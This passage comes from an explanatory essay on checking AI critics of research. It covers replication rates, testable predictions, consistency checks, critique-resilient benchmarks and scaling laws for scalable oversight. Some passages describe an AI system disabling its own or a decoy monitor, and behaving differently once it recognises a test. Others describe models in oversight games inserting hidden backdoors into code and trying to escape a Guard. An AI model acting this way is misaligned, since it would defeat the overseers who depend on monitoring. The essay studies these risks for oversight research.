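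| 55% | 85 | 425 |
| 50% | 190 | 950 |
| 45% | 760 | 3,800 |

Even the example, with 80 claims, is slightly too small. SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, had 274 claims, and at the same rate only about 55 of them would be unconfirmable. Researchers who want a firm answer will probably have to pool several replication projects or choose a field where experiments are cheap.

### Asking the critic for an experiment

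A failed replication only weakly supports a particular criticism. The original finding may be sound, and the replication may have missed the effect by chance, used a poor design or differed from the original in a way that mattered. For a more specific test, researchers can require the critic to name an experiment and predict its result if the flaw is real, then run the experiment.

Suppose researchers publish a paper reporting that a training method raises a model's honesty score by 10 points. A critic objects that the method only makes answers longer, and that graders mistake length for honesty. The critic proposes cutting all the answers to the same length and predicts that the gain will fall below 2 points. The researchers predict that it will stay above 8. Experts may be unable to tell from the paper who is right, but they can understand both predictions, and the result could settle the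 dispute.

The predicted result is strong evidence of a flaw only if it would be unlikely in sound work. Suppose experts think there is a 40% chance that the flaw is real, and that a real flaw would produce the predicted result 80% of the time. If the result would occur only 20% of the time without the flaw, seeing it raises the chance of a real flaw to 73% (0.32 / 0.44). If it would occur 70% of the time without the flaw, the chance rises only to 43% (0.32 / 0.74). People who rely on the experiment don't have to understand the flaw fully, but they do have to understand why the experiment is evidence about it. If they can't follow that argument, they still have to trust the critic.

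Models may not offer testable predictions unless someone asks for them. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent propose changes to machine-learning experiments and checked the proposals for six elements of a testable prediction, such as a numerical target and a result that would prove the prediction wrong. None of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six, but 59 of 60 did when the researchers explicitly asked for them. The requested predictions were no more accurate. They gave the right direction of change 58% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary proposals that made a claim. The agent was also overconfident, as its ranges were meant to contain the result 80% of the time but did so in 33 of 59 cases.

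A critic that proposes several experiments and reports only the best result may appear to find a flaw in sound work by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests on sound work, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called POPPER that deals with this problem. One AI agent works out a measurable consequence of a hypothesis and designs a test of it. Another runs the test and reports a *p*-value, which is small when the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. POPPER converts each *p*-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20, which keeps the chance of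 accepting a false hypothesis at or below 5% however many tests it runs.

In one published example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune protein. The figures fit the conversion e = 0.5/√*p*:

| Test | *p*-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
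| Variants that affect the gene's activity | No result | 0.5 (implied by the total) | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The tests that found nothing lowered the total, so the agent could not hide them. Researchers could use the same method on a critic by treating "this flaw is real" as the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues list the conditions under which the 5% guarantee holds:

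- If the hypothesis is false, each test must have nothing to find.
- The agent must design each test without seeing the data for it.
- The decision to stop must depend only on what the agent has already seen.

The hardest condition to meet in a critique is that each test must have nothing to find if the criticism is false. Suppose a critic claims that a dataset contains mislabelled examples and predicts that models trained on it will score below 90%. If models would score below 90% even with perfect labels, the critic can accumulate evidence against a sound dataset. POPPER uses a model to check that each test is relevant, but that model can make the same mistake as the critic. For important criticisms, people should check the tests' relevance themselves.

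### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can predict correctly that a finding will fail and still be wrong about why. Son and colleagues' case studies include a mathematics paper that its authors withdrew because of a gap in the proofs of two main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors, but only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. If Son and colleagues had scored only whether a model called the paper flawed, both models would have been marked correct.

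A correct forecast may not come from anything like a scientific argument. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards and found that they also did very well on BrainBench. The models had evidently learned useful patterns, but a reader would learn little from their choices about what was wrong with an altered abstract. Such a model may be good at picking out papers that deserve a second look without being good at criticizing them.

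Researchers can test separately whether a critic's reasons are informative. Ning and colleagues did this for explanations of planned experiments. They asked a model to forecast the result of a change to an experiment, first from a description alone and then with an AI-written explanation of why the change should matter. A third condition used an explanation from another run of the same experiment with a different random seed. The table gives results for 72 experiments on predicting how chemicals behave in laboratory tests.

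| What the forecasting model saw | Average difference between two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Description and matching explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Description and explanation from another run | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The explanations made the forecasts much more consistent but hardly more accurate, so agreement between forecasts would have been a misleading sign of reliability. The test could detect a useful explanation. In a separate check, the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew was at work, and the average error fell by 2.6 percentage points.

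Researchers could adapt this method by having forecasters predict replications with no critique, a critique of the paper in question, and a critique of a different paper in the same field. If only the critique of the paper in question improves the forecasts, its content is informative. This guards against critiques that merely sound expert, but it doesn't show that every reason in a critique is correct. To check each reason, the critic still has to name an experiment that would test it.

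### Leaked results, long waits and missing flaws

The main danger in a backward design is leakage, where the critic reports a flaw it memorised from its training data. The papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test set date from 2007 to 2024, and the models they tested are from 2025. They turned off web search, and argue that a model is unlikely to memorise a text that appears only a few times in its training data. Son and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards. That reduced the risk for the models of the time, but newer models may have trained on the corrections, or on SPOT itself.

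A model's stated cutoff date does not guarantee that the model hasn't seen later results. Xi and colleagues note that the date typically covers only pretraining, and developers do not promise to keep newer material out of later training stages. Researchers can look for signs of leakage, as Luo and colleagues did when they checked that models scored no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. But only a forward design in which the critiques are complete before the results exist rules out leakage. A hash proves that nobody changed the critiques afterwards, but doesn't show whether the critic had already seen the results.

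A forward design can take years to produce results. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. For retractions, *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a median delay of two years after publication. By the time the results arrive, developers will probably have replaced the critic several times.

Researchers can avoid some of the delay by keeping completed results secret and testing each new critic on them, although every reuse risks leaking them. They can also choose faster experiments. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained an AI agent to replicate papers, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers kept out of its training. Such agents could greatly speed up replication in fields where experiments run on a computer, but the agents might share the critic's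 misconceptions, so people should repeat a sample of the replications themselves.

Researchers can check some criticisms by rerunning the original analysis, without collecting new data. SCORE reran the analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them. A rerun can expose a calculation error but not a fluke in the data. SCORE also found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so researchers need to choose the check that fits the critic's claim.

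Backward studies also suffer from selection bias, because they include only flaws that someone eventually found, and readers look hardest at papers that are famous or already under suspicion. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing findings at random before the critic sees them. Metaculus' *Transparent Replications* describes a continuing project in which the organisation Clearer Thinking replicates randomly chosen new psychology papers while users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the results.

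Choosing findings at random works only if the chosen findings are actually replicated. SCORE selected 1,500 papers as eligible but started work on 198 and completed 164, because many studies were impractical to repeat or nobody suitable was available to repeat them. Researchers should therefore report which findings they dropped and how many of those the critic had flagged.

Even complete random replication misses some flaws. If the original study and the replication both use a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, the effect will appear in both. A critic's correct objection to the questionnaire will then be counted as a false alarm. An experiment designed by the critic could reveal the flaw, for example by comparing the questionnaire with a different measure.

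### When confirming the flaw is the harm

Sometimes the event that would confirm a criticism is the one the critic warned about. Suppose a critic says that a safety assessment has overlooked a way for an AI system to switch off its own monitoring. The developers could test this by deploying the system, but if the critic is right, they will find out from an accident. Sealing the critique, choosing cases at random and speeding up replication do not solve this problem.

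Warnings that people act on also distort the record. Suppose a critic issues 100 warnings, of which 60 are correct. Developers act on 50 of the correct warnings and 20 of the mistaken ones, and nothing bad happens in those cases. That leaves 30 ignored warnings, of which 10 come true. Someone who counted only these would conclude that the critic is right a third of the time, not 60%. Researchers can correct for this by choosing at random which warnings to act on when the possible harm is minor, such as a confusing web page, but they cannot do so when the harm is serious.

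The best substitute is to ask the critic for an earlier, harmless sign of the flaw. In the monitoring example, the critic might predict that the system will try to disable a decoy monitor in more than 5% of runs in an isolated test environment. Researchers can run that experiment safely. To apply the result, they must assume that the system behaves the same way in use, but a capable system may recognise the test and behave differently. If the decoy monitor stays on, the developers have learned something about the system but have not refuted the criticism.

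## What can be learned when nothing confirms the flaw

For some claimed flaws, no expert can judge the claim, no test applies, and developers cannot safely wait for a later event to settle it. Researchers can still collect indirect evidence. They can look for contradictions between a model's answers, see whether its work survives criticism, compare how well it detects flaws with how well it explains them, or measure oversight on easier cases and project the trend to harder ones.

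### Contradictions

If a model gives two answers that cannot both be true, people can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which one or what the right answer is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test models that are better than people at a task. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. Whatever the true chance is, the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive it to win the tournament.

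Chess engines are a good test case because they play far better than people, and nobody can reliably say whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But in a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in several orientations. Its evaluations, which run from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), differed between orientations by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Even a beginner can see that something is wrong when this happens. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended.

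Language models contradicted themselves more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chances of two events and for the chance of each event given the other. The four numbers must satisfy Bayes' rule, but in 59% of cases they strongly violated it. When GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, it refused bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

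Researchers could test a critic in the same way. Suppose a critic judges whether each of 100 steps in an argument is valid, once in each of two equivalent wordings, and gives opposite verdicts on 20 steps. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 verdicts (10%) are wrong. On the other 80 steps, both verdicts may be right or both may be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the critic made its mistakes independently in the two wordings, and was right more often than not, its error rate would be about 11%. But a critic with a misconception will probably make the same mistake in both wordings.

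Recent models still fail simple consistency checks. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, such as one with a double negative. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. If it had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every version, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time.

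Gu and Chen had an answer key, so they could also detect consistent mistakes. When they set GPT-5.4 to reason for longer, it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some". Without the key, a consistency check would miss the mistake on any question where the model gave this answer to all five versions.

A model can be more consistent without being more accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a medical concept, and later asked each model whether its own output had that property. The researchers compared the results with physician-confirmed mistakes that AI models had made on realistic clinical cases. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after they controlled for benchmark scores. Ten models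 are too few to show why, but one possible reason is that a model with a stable false belief applies it both when it writes an answer and when it checks the answer.

Forecasting gives a more encouraging result. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. On a second, statistical measure, the more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, with a correlation of 0.85 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 for questions based on news articles. Scores on a general knowledge test predicted forecasting accuracy less well (0.55 and 0.38).

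Some consistency checks predict accuracy much better than others. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and this check had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy on the news questions. The same model fails a check on conditional probabilities. The chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The conditional probability check was one of those that best predicted accuracy.

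Consistency also becomes less informative when developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they used to adjust it, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Anyone who uses contradictions to evaluate a critic should therefore keep some of the consistency checks out of its training.

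### Survival under criticism

If capable critics have tried to find an error in an answer and failed, the answer is more likely to be right. Critique-resilient benchmarking, the scheme proposed by Marro and colleagues, turns this idea into a way of comparing models without an answer key. It treats an answer as correct if no rival model produces a valid objection to it that someone can check locally. In their experiment with eight models, it worked as follows:

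1. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer.
2. The other models looked for faults in the question and the answer. A single upheld objection removed the question.
3. Every other model answered the question.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepted each answer or objected that it was wrong or too obscure to check.
5. The two models could argue about the objection for up to five turns each. The remaining models then voted on it, and if they were not unanimous, a person decided.

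This produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or PhDs in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours in total on the disputes. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence.

The researchers gave each model a rating that rose when its answers survived, especially on hard questions. The ratings correlated well with scores on three sets of competition problems (0.82 to 0.85). A correlation this high is fairly easy to get, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and even a crude measure would put many of them in the right order.

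The larger the share of wrong answers that critics expose, the more likely it is that an answer which survives criticism is right. Suppose 70% of answers are right and adjudicators never uphold an objection to a right one. If critics expose 80% of the wrong answers, 92% of the survivors are right. If they expose only 20%, the figure is 74%, barely above the original 70%.

When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error. These explanations have opposite implications for the critic's rating, and the results of the contest do not show which is correct. Marro and colleagues considered rating each model separately as a critic but dropped the idea for this reason.

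Contradictions can reveal that some errors were missed, because two incompatible answers cannot both be right. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had shown to be wrong, GPT-5.4 classified 160 (4.2%) as incompatible. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the scheme misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be right, but leading models would also agree if they shared a misconception.

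The scheme reduces what people have to understand, but someone must still be able to judge each objection. If a critic correctly objects to a step but the adjudicators leave the objection unresolved, the case drops out of the ratings. If the critic objects that the answer is too obscure to check, the answer may lose even if it is correct. This rule makes sense for people who want work they can rely on, but it means the ratings reward answers whose errors people could confirm.

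Survival is therefore weakest as evidence when adjudicators cannot verify the errors, which is when it would be most useful. If every error in a set of answers were above the adjudicators' verification ceiling, the adjudicators would never uphold a valid objection, and the 70% in the example would stay at 70% however good the critics were.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. If researchers could measure the gap between these two abilities, they might learn how many flaws a critic detects but doesn't explain. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure it alongside their experiment on helping evaluators. They trained the same model to write answers, to predict whether an answer had a flaw, and to write critiques. The part that predicts flaws is called a discriminator.

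To put detecting and explaining on the same scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways:

- The discriminator chose the answer it considered less likely to be flawed.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, a judge decided whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the answer with the less serious problem won.

The gap between detecting and explaining is the quality of the answers chosen using the discriminator minus the quality of those chosen using critiques. Quality can be measured by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing at random would give 50%, and choosing perfectly would give 75%. For example, if answers chosen using the discriminator won 68% of the time and those chosen using critiques won 60%, the gap would be 8 percentage points.

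| Task | Which method chose better answers? |
|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Discriminator, by about the same margin at every model size |
| Finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula | Discriminator |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | Critiques |
| Answering two multiple-choice questions about a text | Critiques |

People judged the summaries and their critiques. For the other tasks, a program that knew the right answers did the judging.

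Critiques can score higher than the discriminator because a judge checks them against the truth. A model that is unsure whether the third digit of a sum is wrong can claim that it is, and the judge will reject the claim if it is false, but the discriminator gets no such help. A gap of zero between the two therefore doesn't show that a model explains every flaw it detects, since the judge's help may offset the flaws it fails to explain.

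The gap on summaries is more interesting for oversight because it suggests that the models used information about summary quality that they left out of their critiques. The gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. In a further test, people who saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one made better choices but still seemed to do worse than the discriminator, so the gap was probably not just due to an unlucky choice of critique.

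However, the missing information may be something other than a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that the discriminator might identify a summary's writer from the style, and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be poor. It would then be right more often than chance without detecting any flaw in the summary itself. The experiment also treated people's ratings as correct, so the discriminator could score well by predicting what raters would dislike, including things they were wrong to dislike.

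McAleese and colleagues found that a discriminator can also miss flaws that a critic catches. They trained discriminators to tell edited code from unedited code, using a large amount of extra data to make them as good as possible. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

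This result makes the gap harder to interpret, because a discriminator's score is not an upper limit on the flaws a model could explain. Both experiments also measured the gap on work that somebody could judge. When the work is beyond anyone's ability to judge, there are no reliable labels for training the discriminator or checking its outputs.

Suppose researchers apply both methods to 1,000 answers of this kind. The discriminator flags 200, and people confirm a critique of 150 of those. The remaining 50 may contain flaws that the critic could not explain or that people could not confirm. But if the discriminator wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, it would flag about 42 of the 850 answers without a confirmed critique even if all 850 were sound. False alarms could therefore account for most of the 50 unexplained flags, and the 5% is a guess unless the researchers have similar answers that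 they know to be sound.

The unexplained flags are still worth following up. Researchers could ask for more critiques of the flagged answers, show the answers to other experts, or ask the critic to propose an experiment that would reveal the suspected flaw.

### Projecting from smaller gaps

Researchers can also measure oversight where they have a reference, steadily widen the gap in ability between the evaluator and the stronger system it oversees, and project the trend to cases with no reference. The sandwiching experiments each cover one or two such gaps. A projection needs measurements at many gaps, and it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue.

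The most developed attempt is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to oversee another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. They measured each model's skill at each role with an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

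1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a 400-point disadvantage it is 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers. They fitted straight lines to the points to estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini of any general ability.

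They also considered overseeing a much stronger model in several steps. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is easier than one big jump, but all of them have to succeed. Three independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, have a 73% chance of all succeeding. The table gives the projected success rates for the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

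| Game | The Guard's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Even the best figure is poor, since a judge who picked a debater at random would be right 50% of the time. The projected rates fall as the gap widens.

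For the projections in the table, Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines stay straight, so that no rating levels off. They do not expect that to hold everywhere. Their general model has a flat stretch at the low end, where a player is too weak for extra ability to help, and another at the high end, where a player already plays as well as possible. They found both stretches in a simple counting game, where skill stopped rising once models had worked out the best strategy.

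For a critique study, the change to worry about is at the verification ceiling. Suppose researchers measure how often evaluators with a critic's help correctly judge whether a piece of work is sound:

| Ability gap | If accuracy keeps falling steadily | If evaluators reach their ceiling after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 85% | 85% |
| 200 | 80% | 80% |
| 300 | 75% | 75% |
| 400 | 70% | 50% |

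Up to a gap of 300, the critic's explanations become harder to follow, but the evaluators can still check most of them. At 400, in the last column, they can't follow the explanations at all and can only guess. The first four measurements are the same in both cases, so a projection from them would give 70% in both. More data at the same gaps would make the 70% look more precise without making it more likely to be right. Evaluators could even score below 50% if persuasive but false explanations misled them.

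A larger difference in ability also doesn't always make the flaw harder to spot. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to add a backdoor that passed the program's tests, gave a wrong output on an input it chose, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder for the Guard to spot. A trend across these models is therefore weak evidence of what happens when flaws become harder to recognise.

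Marro and colleagues tested part of the projection idea by having each model replace the human adjudicators. The rankings hardly changed, even when GPT-3.5 decided disputes about much stronger models' answers. This is good evidence that judging a local objection can be much easier than solving the problem. But the models' verdicts were compared with human verdicts, so the evidence covers only objections that people could judge.

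Researchers can make a projection more credible by setting aside the results for the largest gaps they can measure, predicting them from the results for smaller gaps, and checking the predictions. They should also record the gap at which evaluators can no longer tell true explanations of flaws from false ones. Finding that limit requires someone who knows which explanations are true. A specialist can fill this role when the evaluators are undergraduates, but there may be nobody to fill it when they are the best specialists.
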